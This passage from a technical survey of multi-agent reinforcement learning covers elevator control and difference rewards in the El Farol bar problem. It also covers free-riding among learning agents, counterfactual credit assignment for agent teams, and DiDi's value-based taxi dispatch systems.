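Information about calls mattered much more than information about the other cars. With full information about calls and none about the other cars, the result was still well below the 674 of zoning. The hand-built rules helped here, since when a rule bars a car from stopping at a floor, that is in effect information that another car is already there. More detail did not always help. A count of calls above and below worked better than a list of the floors with calls. Without any information about calls, adding the positions of the other cars made performance worse. Some of these differences may be noise, but a network also has to learn how to use each additional input.

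### Later elevator studies

In *Marginalizing Out Future Passengers in Group Elevator Control*, Nikovski and Brand (2012) considered the approach promising in theory but impractical for commercial systems. They objected that it took 60,000 hours of simulation to learn a single traffic pattern and cut waiting times by only 2.65%. That percentage matches the difference between 15.1 seconds for ESA and 14.7 for RLd in the 1998 results. Against the version of ESA that has to estimate queue lengths, the reduction is about 7%. Training is also needed only once, and the finished networks run quickly. The objection that the system learned only one traffic pattern is stronger. Crites and Barto acknowledged that a real system would also have to learn the morning rush and traffic between floors, and would need additional actions, such as holding a car at the lobby.

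Wan and colleagues trained a single controller for four cars on 320 simulated days of mixed traffic. At first, updates from different times of day changed the network's parameters in conflicting ways, as can happen when agents with different roles share a network. After they removed the conflicting parts of the updates and added information about passenger arrivals, the average wait over the whole day fell from 61.2 to 47.6 seconds. The best conventional method they tested averaged 66.6 seconds.

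Researchers still disagree about whether to control elevators centrally. Le, Joegensen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Elevator Performance with SARL Multi-Agent Systems*, compared central and distributed agents and favoured the distributed ones for their responsiveness, efficiency and adaptability. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet came to the opposite conclusion. One of their networks estimated the value of each combination of up to three elevators that could answer a call. The other had a separate branch for each of the six elevators to decide whether that elevator should respond. Both cut passengers' time by about 10% compared with a rule-based controller, but the network with branches used more energy and sometimes sent no elevator at all.

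The timing of the decisions may explain why separate choices caused more trouble there than in Crites and Barto's building. The six branches decide about the same call at the same moment, so each can leave it to the others. Crites and Barto's cars decide one after another as they approach a floor, and a call that one car passes stays open for the next.

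## The bar problem and each agent's contribution to the total

Crites and Barto's elevator cars needed a lot of simulated traffic to learn, partly because each car's penalty also depended on passengers that other cars were serving. Another option is to give each agent a reward that measures its own effect. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, treat this as the design problem of choosing private rewards that will lead separate learners to achieve a goal for the whole system. One answer is to subtract what the team would have earned without the agent from what it earned with the agent. This difference is the agent's *marginal contribution*, and a reward of this form is a *difference reward*.

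### Choosing a night at the bar

In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur described a bar that people enjoy only when it is not too crowded. If most of them expect a quiet night, they all turn up and the bar is full. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, adapted the problem for learning agents. Each week, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights. If xₖ agents attend on night k, the system's reward for the week is

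R = Σₖ αₖ xₖ e^(−xₖ/6)

The weight αₖ is the importance of night k. Each night's reward rises until six agents attend and then falls. The bar can comfortably take 42 agents across all the nights, but there are four times that many. In one version of the problem, every night has a weight of 1, and in the other, one night has a weight of 7 and the rest have a weight of 0.

When all nights count equally, the best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. The seventh night then contributes almost nothing, but the total is about 13.2, compared with only 3.1 for an even spread of 24 agents per night.

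The agents learn much as Claus and Boutilier's independent learners do. Each keeps its own estimate for every night, and the agents pool no experience. Wolpert and colleagues changed only the reward:

- **Equal share:** the night's reward divided by the number of agents who attended.
- **Team reward:** the full R, given to every agent.
- **Wonderful life reward:** R minus the value of R with the agent taken out of its chosen night. The name comes from Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, whose hero sees what the world would be like if he had never been born.

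For a night with a weight of 1, the rewards depend on attendance as follows:

| Agents attending | Night's reward | Equal share | Wonderful life reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| 6 | 2.207 | 0.368 | 0.034 |
| 7 | 2.180 | 0.311 | −0.027 |
| 24 | 0.440 | 0.018 | −0.058 |
| 132 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The equal share is positive however crowded the bar is, so an agent never learns from it that its attendance lowers the total. The wonderful life reward becomes negative when a seventh agent attends the same night. It also makes the best arrangement stable, because no agent gains by switching nights. An agent on the crowded night receives about 0 and would receive −0.027 if it joined a night that already has six agents. One of those six would lose 0.034 by moving to the crowded night.

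### Why the agent and the team stay aligned

Write R(a, o) for the team's reward when one agent takes action a and the others take actions o, and R(∅, o) for the reward without that agent. The agent's difference reward is

D(a) = R(a, o) − R(∅, o)

If the agent switches from action b to action a while the others do the same as before, its reward changes by

D(a) − D(b) = R(a, o) − R(b, o)

The subtracted term does not depend on the agent's own action, so it cancels when we compare the agent's rewards for two actions. Switching from one action to the other therefore changes the agent's reward and the team's reward by the same amount.

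The full team reward also has this property, but equal shares do not, even though they add up to the team's reward. Suppose only one night counts and six agents attend it, for a total of 15.45. If a seventh agent joins them, its share rises from 0 to 2.18, but the total falls to 15.26. Its wonderful life reward would be −0.19, the change in the team's total.

The argument covers only changes by one agent at a time. When no agent can improve its difference reward alone, no agent can improve the team's result by changing its action alone, but two agents changing together still might. For example, the safe combination in Claus and Boutilier's penalty game would remain an equilibrium under difference rewards.

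### Why the signal is less noisy

The team reward for an agent that chose Tuesday also includes the rewards from the other six nights. If attendance on Friday goes from 6 to 12, Friday's reward drops by 0.58. The sixth agent on Tuesday adds only 0.034, so a change on another night can far outweigh its effect. The wonderful life reward excludes the other nights, because they contribute equally to both terms of the subtraction and cancel out. It also requires less information, since the agent can calculate it from the attendance on its own night.

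Subtraction works in a similar way for agents that adjust a policy directly. These agents make an action more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. If b is the subtracted amount and π(a) is the probability of action a, then b changes the average update by

Σₐ π(a) ∇log π(a) b = b ∇Σₐ π(a) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of an agent's actions always sum to 1, so their sum has no gradient. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, proved that subtracting a neural network's estimate does not change the average direction of the updates, even if the estimate is wrong, as long as the subtracted amount does not depend on the agent's own action. A bad estimate does make the updates noisier.

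### Results over 50 runs

Wolpert and colleagues averaged 50 runs for each reward, using the same learning settings for all of them. Equal shares gave poor results that got worse as the agents learned. When only one night counted, every agent had a reason to choose it, so it became overcrowded and they all received less.

The team reward and the wonderful life reward both led to the best result, but the wonderful life reward did so much faster. With one important night, the team reward took 1,250 weeks. The paper calls this five times worse than the wonderful life reward, while *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, by Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, reports "more than 4 times" for the same experiment. The wonderful life reward therefore took roughly 250 to 310 weeks. With seven equal nights, the team reward took 6,500 weeks. Both accounts put this at more than 30 times as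 long as the wonderful life reward, which therefore took fewer than 220 weeks.

In a typical run with equal nights, the reward at week 2,000 was 13.05 with the wonderful life reward, 6.01 with the team reward and 3.25 with equal shares. The agents with equal shares had spread themselves evenly, and their result was close to the 3.1 that an even spread gives. Wolpert and colleagues also varied the number of agents in the version with one important night. By week 2,000, the team reward worked well for small groups and worse for larger ones, while the number of agents hardly affected results with the wonderful life reward.

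### The couriers again

In the example with two zones, A's difference reward is the team's earnings minus what B would have earned alone:

| | B goes to X | B goes to Y |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to X | 10 − 10 = 0 | 16 − 6 = 10 |
| A goes to Y | 16 − 10 = 6 | 6 − 6 = 0 |

If B goes to X with probability p, X is worth 10 − 10p to A and Y is worth 6p. Y is better when p is above 0.625, the same threshold as under the team reward. When each courier was paid its own earnings, the threshold was 0.875, so a courier would stay in X too long.

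The subtraction does not make the couriers coordinate. With a partner who chooses at random, X still has the higher average, 5 compared with 3, and both couriers still learn to drive there. The subtraction also does not reduce the noise in such a small team. As B's choice varies, the team reward varies by 6 when A is at X and by 10 when A is at Y, while the difference reward varies by 10 at X and by 6 at Y. The subtraction helps when much else affects the team reward. If the company had 50 more couriers across the city, the team reward would include all their earnings, which could easily hide the difference of 2 between A's options. The difference reward would leave those earnings out.

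The contributions also need not add up to the total. When both couriers go to X, each contributes 0, although together they earn 10. The *Shapley value*, a concept from cooperative game theory, splits the total by averaging each member's contribution over every order in which the team could assemble. The first courier to arrive at X adds 10 and the second adds nothing, so each receives 5. But each also earns 5 on average from the coin toss, so paying couriers their Shapley values brings back the wrong threshold of 0.875. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) shows more generally that if contributions are calculated by deleting agents, only the contribution to the full team is guaranteed to push learning in the direction that raises the team's total.

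### Free-riding

An agent free-rides when it leaves the work to others and still benefits from the result. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses a condition from the economist Bengt Holmström. An effort is worthwhile for the team but not for the agent when the agent loses less by making it than the team gains, but more than the agent's share of that gain. Suppose a predator loses 1 by chasing prey, and the chase adds 4 to the expected value of the group's kills. If six predators split every kill evenly, the one that chases gets back only 0.67, so it does better by staying put.

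In *Sharing is Not Needed*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues tested this with simulated predators hunting a prey that also learned. The predators received a reward only for a kill, which happened in 20% of bites, and each received a penalty for its own movement in proportion to the force it used. A "selfish index" determined how they divided the reward for a kill. At 0 they shared it equally, and at the highest setting nearly all of it went to the predator closest to the prey.

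Selfish predators killed more prey than sharing ones, and their kills increased steadily with group size. With equal sharing, larger groups did no better or did worse. Sharing predators almost stopped moving when there was a small penalty for moving, whereas selfish ones kept hunting at the highest penalty tested. When Zhao and colleagues took predators that had learned to hunt with selfish rewards and trained them for another 60,000 episodes with shared rewards, the number of kills fell significantly.

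Free-riding cannot be the whole explanation, because kills also fell in the retraining test when movement carried no penalty and a predator had nothing to gain from staying still. Noise in the shared reward may have contributed, since a predator received the same share whether it had helped or not.

The experiment is also weak evidence about a full team reward, because the predators shared the benefits of a kill but not the effort of the chase. With a team reward that deducted everyone's effort, or with a difference reward, the predator in the example would gain a net 3 from running. Zhao and colleagues tested neither reward. They used one learning algorithm and scored groups by kills, without deducting effort.

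Selfish rewards can fail badly in other tasks. *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a test with two agents in a corridor that has a goal at each end and one in the middle. Each goal gives a reward of 1, each step subtracts 0.01, and the game ends as soon as anyone reaches a goal. If each agent walks to its own end, both collect a reward. Selfish learners instead raced for the nearer middle goal, where only one could win, and averaged about 0.5 out of a possible 1. To fix this, Yi and colleagues let agents learn how much of their reward to pass on to their neighbours.

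A difference reward would also remove the reason to race. Suppose B is heading for its own end. If A takes the middle goal, the game ends before B arrives and the team earns 1, which B would have earned anyway, so A's contribution is 0. If A walks to its own end instead, the team earns 2 and A's contribution is 1, ignoring step penalties.

Whether an agent free-rides also depends on how closely it follows its private payoff. Malenfant let language models either keep a small reward or give it up to reveal a fact that would help a partner. GPT-5.6 Sol never revealed the fact when its share of the team's gain was just below the break-even point and always revealed it when its share was just above. Claude Fable 5 revealed the fact in 97.9% of the cases where doing so left it worse off, even though it had understood the payoffs.

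### When the others would have acted differently

The wonderful life reward removes an agent from the formula but keeps everyone else's actions the same. In a case built by Wolpert and colleagues, each "leader" had two "followers" that always copied its choice of night. Removing the leader while leaving the followers where they were gave a combination that could never occur. With rewards chosen to exploit this, leaders that maximised their own reward drove the team's reward to its minimum.

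To solve this, they looked for agents whose choices were correlated, grouped them in threes and removed each group as a unit. When they regrouped the agents after 500 weeks, performance jumped to the optimum.

Designers must also decide what "without the agent" means, because some agents, such as an elevator car in its shaft, cannot be removed. Designers can substitute a default action, such as standing still, or average over the actions the agent might have chosen under its current policy. COMA, which a later section covers, uses this average with a learned critic.

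### Estimating the result without the agent

The bar's reward is a known formula, so recalculating it without one agent takes almost no computation. In most systems, someone has to simulate or estimate what the reward would have been without that agent.

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) uses a simulator that can return to any earlier moment. Eight units (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a spreading fire. After each step, the simulator repeats the step without one unit's intervention and measures how much more would have burned. Both versions use the same random numbers. Using different random numbers made the variance of this measurement 934 times larger because of chance differences in how the fire spread.

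The burn score measures how much of the map burned and for how long. It was 20.9% after training with the difference reward, compared with 26.6% with the team reward and 24.7% with a simple reward for treating cells on or next to the fire. The difference reward gave a lower score in all eight paired training runs against each alternative. It requires a simulator that can be reset and an extra calculation for every agent at every step.

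A learned critic did not work as a substitute for the simulator, and units trained with one scored 27.0%. The four critics that Moghaddasi examined explained over 90% of the variation in the team's return, but the contributions they assigned to single actions were 9 to 42 times too large. Each critic also ranked the possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. A contribution is a small difference between two large predictions, so a critic can predict both accurately and still get the difference wrong.

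Castellini and colleagues proposed training a network to predict only the immediate team reward for a joint action. This is easier than training a critic to predict the whole return, because the network learns by ordinary regression on recorded rewards, while the critic has to learn from its own changing estimates. The reward network still takes all agents' actions as input, so the number of combinations to cover grows as fast as before.

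Teams of language models can often replay their history easily, because most of it is text. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs in which a "thinker" drafts the reasoning and a "solver" gives the answer. The thinker's contribution is the pair's score minus the solver's score when it works alone. For all four models in the main comparison, accuracy on one mathematics test was 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher than with a shared reward. Results on other tests were mixed, and one model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 45%. The method also requires generating and scoring extra answers.

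Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trace Is the State* that deleting the thinker changes what the solver reads, so the comparison measures the value of having a thinker at all rather than the value of the particular message. Their method replaces the message with others the same agent could have written and lets the team finish each time. With four continuations per message, the resulting rankings correlated at 0.69 with a more thorough reference, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. The replay is exact only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, including the results of any tools the agents used.

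Other methods avoid replays. Ben-Gal and Tong studied teams in which every agent answers a mathematics question, a router picks one answer, and only that answer receives a grade. To work out how the team would have done without a particular agent, the method must estimate the quality of the ungraded answers. One version judges an answer by how many other answers to the same question agree with it.

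Before training, the noise of this signal relative to the team reward was 0.41 with three agents, 0.15 with six and 0.09 with nine. In training, none of the contribution signals improved on the team reward with three agents. With nine, agents trained on their contributions beat otherwise identical agents trained on the team reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. They also tolerated a learning rate at which 4 of 10 agents trained on the team reward collapsed. The router in the larger test picked answers at random, so the agents did not affect one another's chances.

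*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that act in turn. The method fits the team's reward as a sum of one term per agent, using the rewards already collected for training. It then samples what the later agents might have done after a different action and scores these alternatives with the fitted sum, so it needs no further calls to the real reward. In a simple simulated task with two agents, sharing the team reward worked slightly better than COSAC. With ten agents, COSAC fell short of the best possible reward by 0.102 on average, compared with 0.125 for the shared reward.

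A sum of separate terms cannot represent every task, as the courier example shows. The average value across the four combinations is 12, and each courier adds 1 to the fitted sum by being at X and subtracts 1 by being at Y. The sum therefore predicts 14 for two couriers at X and 12 for a split, but the true values are 10 and 16. Couriers trained on these predictions would both learn to choose X.

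COSAC can add terms for pairs of agents. In a two-agent game where the reward depended entirely on how the actions matched, adding them reduced the shortfall from 0.144 to 0.084; the shortfall was 0.104 with the shared reward. But the formula becomes harder to fit as the team grows, because the number of possible interaction terms increases much like the number of entries in a joint table.

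## Taxi dispatch at DiDi with one value function for all drivers

The Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi handles tens of millions of trip requests a day. It trains one value function on the trips of all its drivers to estimate how much a driver will earn starting from a given place and time. A central program uses these estimates to match drivers with orders. Xu, Li and colleagues introduced this design, with the values stored in a table, in *Large-Scale Order Dispatch in On-Demand Ride-Hailing Platforms* (2018). DiDi's researchers later replaced the table with a neural network, CVNet, and then developed V1D3, which updates the values throughout the day.

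### From broadcasting orders to matching them

DiDi at first broadcast each order to every driver within a certain radius, and the first to accept it got the trip. Qin, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning*, describe how central dispatching replaced this race. The system collects open orders and free drivers for a few seconds and then assigns them all at once. It gives each possible match of driver i with order j a score ρᵢⱼ and solves

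maximise Σᵢⱼ ρᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

where xᵢⱼ is 1 if driver i gets order j and 0 otherwise. Each driver can take at most one order, and each order can go to at most one driver.

Ten drivers can be matched with ten orders in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such problems, finds the best matching without listing them all, using only the 100 scores for individual driver-order pairs. The dispatcher can therefore coordinate the whole fleet with estimates for single drivers, without learning a joint table.

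Before DiDi used reinforcement learning, it scored each match between a driver and an order by the negative of the pickup distance, which kept the total distance to passengers short. Orders often outnumber drivers, so scoring by fare to raise income would lead the algorithm to pick the most expensive orders even when the drivers were far away, and to repeatedly pass over people with short trips. Scoring by distance, however, ignores where the trip leaves the driver. Two passengers may be equally close, but one is going to a busy station and the other to a suburb where the driver will wait an hour for the next order.

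### A value for every place and time

Xu and colleagues' value function accounts for the destination. A driver's state combines a cell in a hexagonal grid over the city with a time interval of a few minutes. The driver either takes an order and earns the fare or stays idle and earns nothing. The value at the end of the day is zero, so V(s) estimates a driver's discounted earnings from state s until then.

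The training data are the trips and idle movements of all drivers over a period such as a month. Each one updates the same table:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r̂ + γ^(τₑ + τₒ) V(s′) − V(s)]

Here τₑ is the time needed to reach the passenger, τₒ is the length of the trip and r̂ is the discounted fare. The calculation spreads the fare evenly over the trip. With γ = 0.9, a fare of 30 for a trip of three time steps counts as 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. If the driver first needs one step to reach the passenger, the fare counts as 24.4. A long pickup thus makes a trip less valuable without a separate penalty.

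The table covers places and times but not orders. Adding orders would at least square its size, since each order has its own destination and arrival time. DiDi doesn't need the larger table, because the system has each order's fare and destination and can estimate the arrival time, so it can use V to calculate the value of taking the order.

The value function predicts one driver's return, not the company's. Qin and colleagues interpret it as the value of a generic driver. Two drivers in the same cell at the same time have the same value, but the central optimiser can still send them to different passengers.

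The values also depend on how DiDi dispatches. New values change the assignments, which changes drivers' earnings, so DiDi periodically collects new data and retrains the function. Qin and colleagues mention intervals of days to weeks. *RideSkill* (2026) traces a long line of dispatching methods to this combination of a learned value and a matching algorithm. Some of these methods score each pair of vehicle and order directly. For example, one in the *RideGym* (2026) benchmark estimates a Q-value for each pair, then finds the matching with the highest total.

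### How a match gets its score

DiDi scores a match as

ρᵢⱼ = r̂ + γ^Δt V(destination of order j) − V(current position of driver i)

where Δt is the estimated time until the driver becomes free again. This is the TD error that the trip would produce, and it estimates the advantage of taking the order.

In *A Deep Value-network Based Approach for Multi-Driver Order Dispatching*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2019) motivate the formula with two choices, illustrated here with numbers and no discounting. In the first, one driver in a zone worth 10 could take either of two orders.

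| Order | Fare | Value of destination | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a busy zone | 9 | 15 | 9 + 15 − 10 = 14 |
| To a quiet zone | 12 | 5 | 12 + 5 − 10 = 7 |

The lower fare is better because it leaves the driver in a more valuable zone. In the second choice, either of two drivers could take an order that pays 10 and ends in a zone worth 12.

| Driver | Value of current zone | Score |
|---|---|---|
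| In a quiet zone | 8 | 10 + 12 − 8 = 14 |
| In a busy zone | 20 | 10 + 12 − 20 = 2 |

The order should go to the driver in the quiet zone. That driver ends up with 22, and the other keeps prospects worth 20, for a total of 42. If the driver in the busy zone took the order, the total would be 22 + 8 = 30. The difference of 12 equals the difference between the two scores.

Now suppose there is a second order, worth 9 + 15 = 24 in fare and destination value. Both drivers get a trip, and the total score is 22 + 24 − 8 − 20 = 18 whoever takes which. In general, when every driver is matched, the total is

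Σ (fare + destination value) − Σ (value of current position)

and the second sum is the same for every such assignment. The current values cancel. What remains are the fares, the destinations and the pickup times, which differ from pair to pair and decide who takes which order. When drivers outnumber orders, the dispatcher subtracts the current values only of those it sends out, so it prefers to leave drivers idle where their prospects are good. Qin and colleagues regard this as fairer as well, since the trips go to drivers who would otherwise earn less.

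### CVNet replaces the table with a network

A table can only hold learned values for cells that drivers have visited at the relevant time, and many cells have few or no trips. It also cannot include further information, such as the current balance of drivers and orders, and values learned in one city are of no use in another. CVNet (cerebellar value network) addresses these problems without changing the score.

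The network covers the city with hexagonal grids of several sizes. For each location, it combines what it has learned about the cells containing that location, so estimates for a street with hardly any trips can draw on data from the surrounding neighbourhood. During training, a penalty limits how much a small change in the input can change the estimate, which prevents isolated spikes in value. The designers also trained the network with supply and demand figures from slightly different times, since a rush hour can peak half an hour earlier or later than usual. DiDi can reuse the parts of the network that do not concern specific locations when training it for another city.

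Qin and colleagues show CVNet's values for a large Chinese city. The values are higher in the suburbs before the morning rush, because many people there are about to travel to the centre, and higher in the centre before the evening rush.

### V1D3 learns during the day

CVNet learns from past trips. It can receive current supply and demand as inputs, but it still has to generalise from history when, for example, a concert fills one district with passengers. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Value Function is All You Need*, therefore developed V1D3, which also learns from the present day. After each dispatching round, usually every two seconds, the system calculates a TD error for every available driver:

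- δᵢ = fare + γ^Δt V(destination) − V(current position), for a driver who got an order
- δᵢ = γ^Δt V(next position) − V(current position), for a driver who did not

It then adjusts the shared function to reduce the sum of the squared errors, Σᵢ δᵢ².

Idle drivers update the value function just as busy ones do, so a zone's value falls when drivers wait there without getting an order and rises when orders arrive. If a driver waits for one time step in a zone whose value is 20, the target is 0.9 × 20 = 18 and the error is −2. With the tabular rule and V1D3's learning rate of 0.025, this lowers the zone's value by 0.05. Thirty idle drivers would lower it by 1.5 if the system added up their corrections.

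Learning only from the current day has drawbacks. The data are sparse, especially in small cities, and at eight in the morning they contain nothing about the evening. V1D3 therefore blends in a second value function, trained offline on historical trips in the same way as CVNet:

V(s) ← 0.2 V(s) + 0.8 V_offline(s, t)

If the online estimate for a zone is 30 and the historical estimate for that time of day is 20, the new value is 22, and online learning continues from there. This blending happens at five times of day when demand usually changes, such as the start of the morning rush at 6:30. Between those times, the online function takes only location as input, because continuous updating keeps it current.

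Tang and colleagues tested V1D3 in a simulator that replays real requests and drivers' working hours from three cities, using two weekdays and two weekend days from each. The baseline minimises pickup distance. Polar Bear, which won the dispatching track of a 2020 competition at the data-mining conference KDD, learns online but has no offline component. The table shows the increase in total driver income over the baseline, calculated from the reported totals.

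| City and days | CVNet | Polar Bear | V1D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weekdays | 0.5% | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| A, weekends | 1.9% | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| B, weekdays | 0.9% | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| B, weekends | 0.3% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| C, weekdays | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| C, weekends | 2.2% | 5.3% | 8.0% |

Most of the gain in income appears to come from online learning, since Polar Bear already achieves much of it. The benefit of the historical data is clearer for passengers. In City C, where drivers were scarcest, Polar Bear completed 3.8% fewer trips than the baseline on weekdays and 2.9% fewer at weekends, while V1D3 completed 3.0% and 0.5% more. But CVNet assigned drivers to a larger share of requests than V1D3 in five of the six comparisons. Tang and colleagues also tuned V1D3's settings in the same simulator, on a weekday in City A, which may have helped it there.

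### Why an average is the wrong guide to a crowded zone

The value function estimates what a driver in a zone will earn on average, but to place drivers well, the company needs to know how much one more driver would add.

Suppose a zone has ten orders worth 10 each and twelve drivers with equal chances of getting one. The drivers average 100/12 = 8.33. A thirteenth driver can expect 7.69, all of it taken from the other twelve drivers' earnings. The newcomer's marginal contribution, the measure that the wonderful life reward used in the bar problem, is zero because the ten orders already have enough drivers. Expected earnings and marginal contribution differ when drivers outnumber orders. With only eight drivers in the zone, they would be equal, since each driver would earn 10 and a ninth would add 10.

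The matching algorithm does not solve this problem. It prevents two drivers from getting the same order, but it adds the destination's value separately for each trip. If twenty trips end in the same zone, the total includes that zone's value twenty times, as if each driver would find the usual conditions on arrival.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that DiDi's value function is an approximation. It takes only one driver's place and time as input, so it gives the value of a "mean" driver. If it took the whole situation as input, including all the other drivers and orders, the individual values would add up exactly to the value of the system, and the other drivers' values would reflect the effect of an extra driver. The thesis *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DiDi's approach as optimising each driver's income separately. That is accurate for the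 value function, but the matching step maximises the drivers' total score.

Learned values are also hard to reuse because they depend on typical conditions. A zone worth 10 to each of eight drivers is worth only 5 to each of twenty. *RideSkill* notes that value functions transfer poorly to new fleet sizes and levels of demand.

Fast updates help because the estimate falls as idle drivers gather, but it falls towards the new average. Suppose any number of drivers could earn 6 each in another zone, and the value function always equals the current average. Drivers keep moving to the first zone until its average drops below 6, which happens when the seventeenth arrives. Together they earn 100. If seven of them had gone to the other zone, the remaining ten would still have earned 100, and the total would have been 142. Updating therefore limits the crowd, but not to those ten drivers.

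### Repositioning idle drivers

Crowding is most dangerous when the system moves drivers without passengers, since no order limits how many can go to one place. V1D3 does this every five minutes for drivers who have been idle longer than that. It uses the same value function as for dispatching and chooses each driver's destination at random. The probability of going to zone k is

p(k) = e^(γ^Δtₖ V(k)) / Σⱼ e^(γ^Δtⱼ V(j))

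where Δtₖ is the travel time. The driver's current zone is one of the options and has no travel time, so a distant zone must be worth more to be equally attractive.

This is the rule that Tan's hunters used, with a temperature of 1. If three zones have discounted values of 3, 2 and 1, a driver goes to them with probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Of 100 idle drivers in the same place, an average of 67 would go to the best zone, instead of all 100. The formula has no adjustable temperature, so the spread depends on the scale of the values. With values of 30, 20 and 10, almost every driver would go to the best zone.

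Random choice splits up drivers who decide at the same moment, and updates between decisions let the next group react to the previous group's choices. Neither changes what the function estimates. In the example with ten orders, with estimates of 8.33 and 6, 91% of drivers would still go to the crowded zone if travel times were equal.

Tang and colleagues tested how the values respond to a sudden change by running the same simulation with and without it. When they added drivers in one place, its value fell quickly, with smaller drops in the surrounding cells. When they added 300 orders over four minutes, the value rose. In both cases the difference between the runs faded as the system absorbed the drivers or orders. The values moved in the right direction, but the test did not measure whether they moved by the right amount.

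In a second test, a repositioning method controlled 100, 1,000 or 2,000 vehicles. The largest fleet made up more than 20% of all vehicles in the simulation. One rival, TLab, had won the repositioning track of the same competition. It learned from historical data and always sent a vehicle to the destination with the highest estimate.

As the fleet grew from 100 to 2,000, the average hourly income of TLab's vehicles fell by more than 15%, while V1D3's changed by less than 0.7%. With 2,000 vehicles, V1D3's average was 12% higher than TLab's. TLab's average fell even though its estimates took into account the distribution of vehicles and orders across the whole city.

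A version of V1D3 that always chose the highest value helps separate the effects of frequent updates and random choice. It did best with 100 vehicles, when crowding was a minor concern, and beat a policy derived from human drivers' movements by more than 6%. In larger fleets, random choice was more robust. Even without random choice, V1D3 held up better than TLab as the fleet grew, which suggests that frequent updates help considerably. But TLab differs from V1D3 in several other ways, so their exact contribution can't be determined from this comparison.

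### Live tests in DiDi's cities

These percentages come from simulations, and the gains in DiDi's live tests were smaller. A company cannot easily test two dispatching methods side by side in one city because both would draw on the same drivers, so DiDi switched between methods every three hours and reversed their order on alternate days.

After successful tests, DiDi put the table-based method into regular use in more than 20 large Chinese cities. It then tested CVNet in several more cities and found that driver income, the share of requests assigned to a driver and the share of trips completed were 0.5% to 2% higher than with its usual method. Tang and colleagues, who introduced CVNet, reported that in one of these cities income rose by 0.73% and completed trips by 0.49%.

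V1D3's results come only from simulation, but its successor, RLW, went into live operation. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022) dropped the offline value function and kept a simple table of location values, learned online. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that looking up values in this table takes little computation. The live system matches drivers every two seconds and updates the table every ten.

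RLW's other changes deal with practical problems. Many trips fall through after the assignment, so the update weights the two outcomes by the probability p that the passenger completes the trip:

target = p [fare + γV(destination)] + (1 − p) γV(current position)

For the order that pays 10 and takes a driver from a zone worth 8 to one worth 12, the target without discounting is 22 if the trip is certain to be completed. If the chance of completion is 80%, the target is 0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 8 = 19.2. RLW also averages fares over time, so a temporary promotion does not distort the values.

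The score has adjustable weights for the fare and for the change in the driver's prospects. Tuning in simulation gave the fare more weight in the morning, when the table has had little time to learn. In one city, the fare's weight fell from 0.43 at the start of the day to 0.01 at the end.

Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues tested a limited version of RLW for two weeks in five cities outside China and compared it with a standard method that ignores future value. All figures are changes relative to that method.

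| City | Income in simulation | Income in live test | Completion rate in live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, large | +4.3% | +2.0% | +0.3% |
| II, large | +1.4% | +1.3% | +0.7% |
| IV, medium | not reported | +0.3% | +0.5% |
| V, small | not reported | −0.7% | −0.8% |
| VI, small | not reported | +0.1% | −1.1% |

The average income gain, weighted by the number of requests, was 1.34%. The two large cities account for 86% of the requests, so they largely determine this figure. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that RLW offers little in small cities because drivers and passengers are too thinly spread for the choice of match to matter much. They give no margins of error, so it is hard to tell whether the small cities really did worse.

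In late December 2021, DiDi made RLW the main dispatching method in one large international city. Because there were no alternating periods to compare, Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues used data from 36 other cities to estimate what would have happened without the change. They put the improvement at about 5.3%. This figure is for an undisclosed mixture of performance measures, so it isn't comparable with the 1.34% income gain. They attribute part of the difference to the alternating tests, which can miss long-term benefits, but say seasonal changes may also have contributed.

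Newer systems are still compared with V1D3 and RLW. *GenMatch* (2026), evaluated in five of DiDi's international cities, models how candidate matches affect one another instead of relying on better values for individual pairs.

### CoopRide makes parts of the city the agents

*CoopRide* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) changed both the agents and the return that the value function predicts. Each agent is one of 100 to 143 hexagonal cells of a city. It decides which orders the drivers in its cell will serve, and can give a driver a "virtual order", a trip to another cell without a passenger or a fare.

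A cell that cared only about its own fares would keep idle drivers even if another part of the city needed them. CoopRide therefore trains cell i on a mixture of all cells' rewards:

rᵢ^C = Σⱼ Φᵢⱼ rⱼ

The weight Φᵢⱼ determines how much fares earned in cell j count toward cell i's reward. All cells share one policy and one value network. The value network predicts the discounted sum of these mixed rewards and serves as the policy's critic, so its output no longer goes into a matching algorithm. A second value network predicts the whole city's return, and the training procedure uses it to adjust the weights Φᵢⱼ in the direction that increases the city's total fares.

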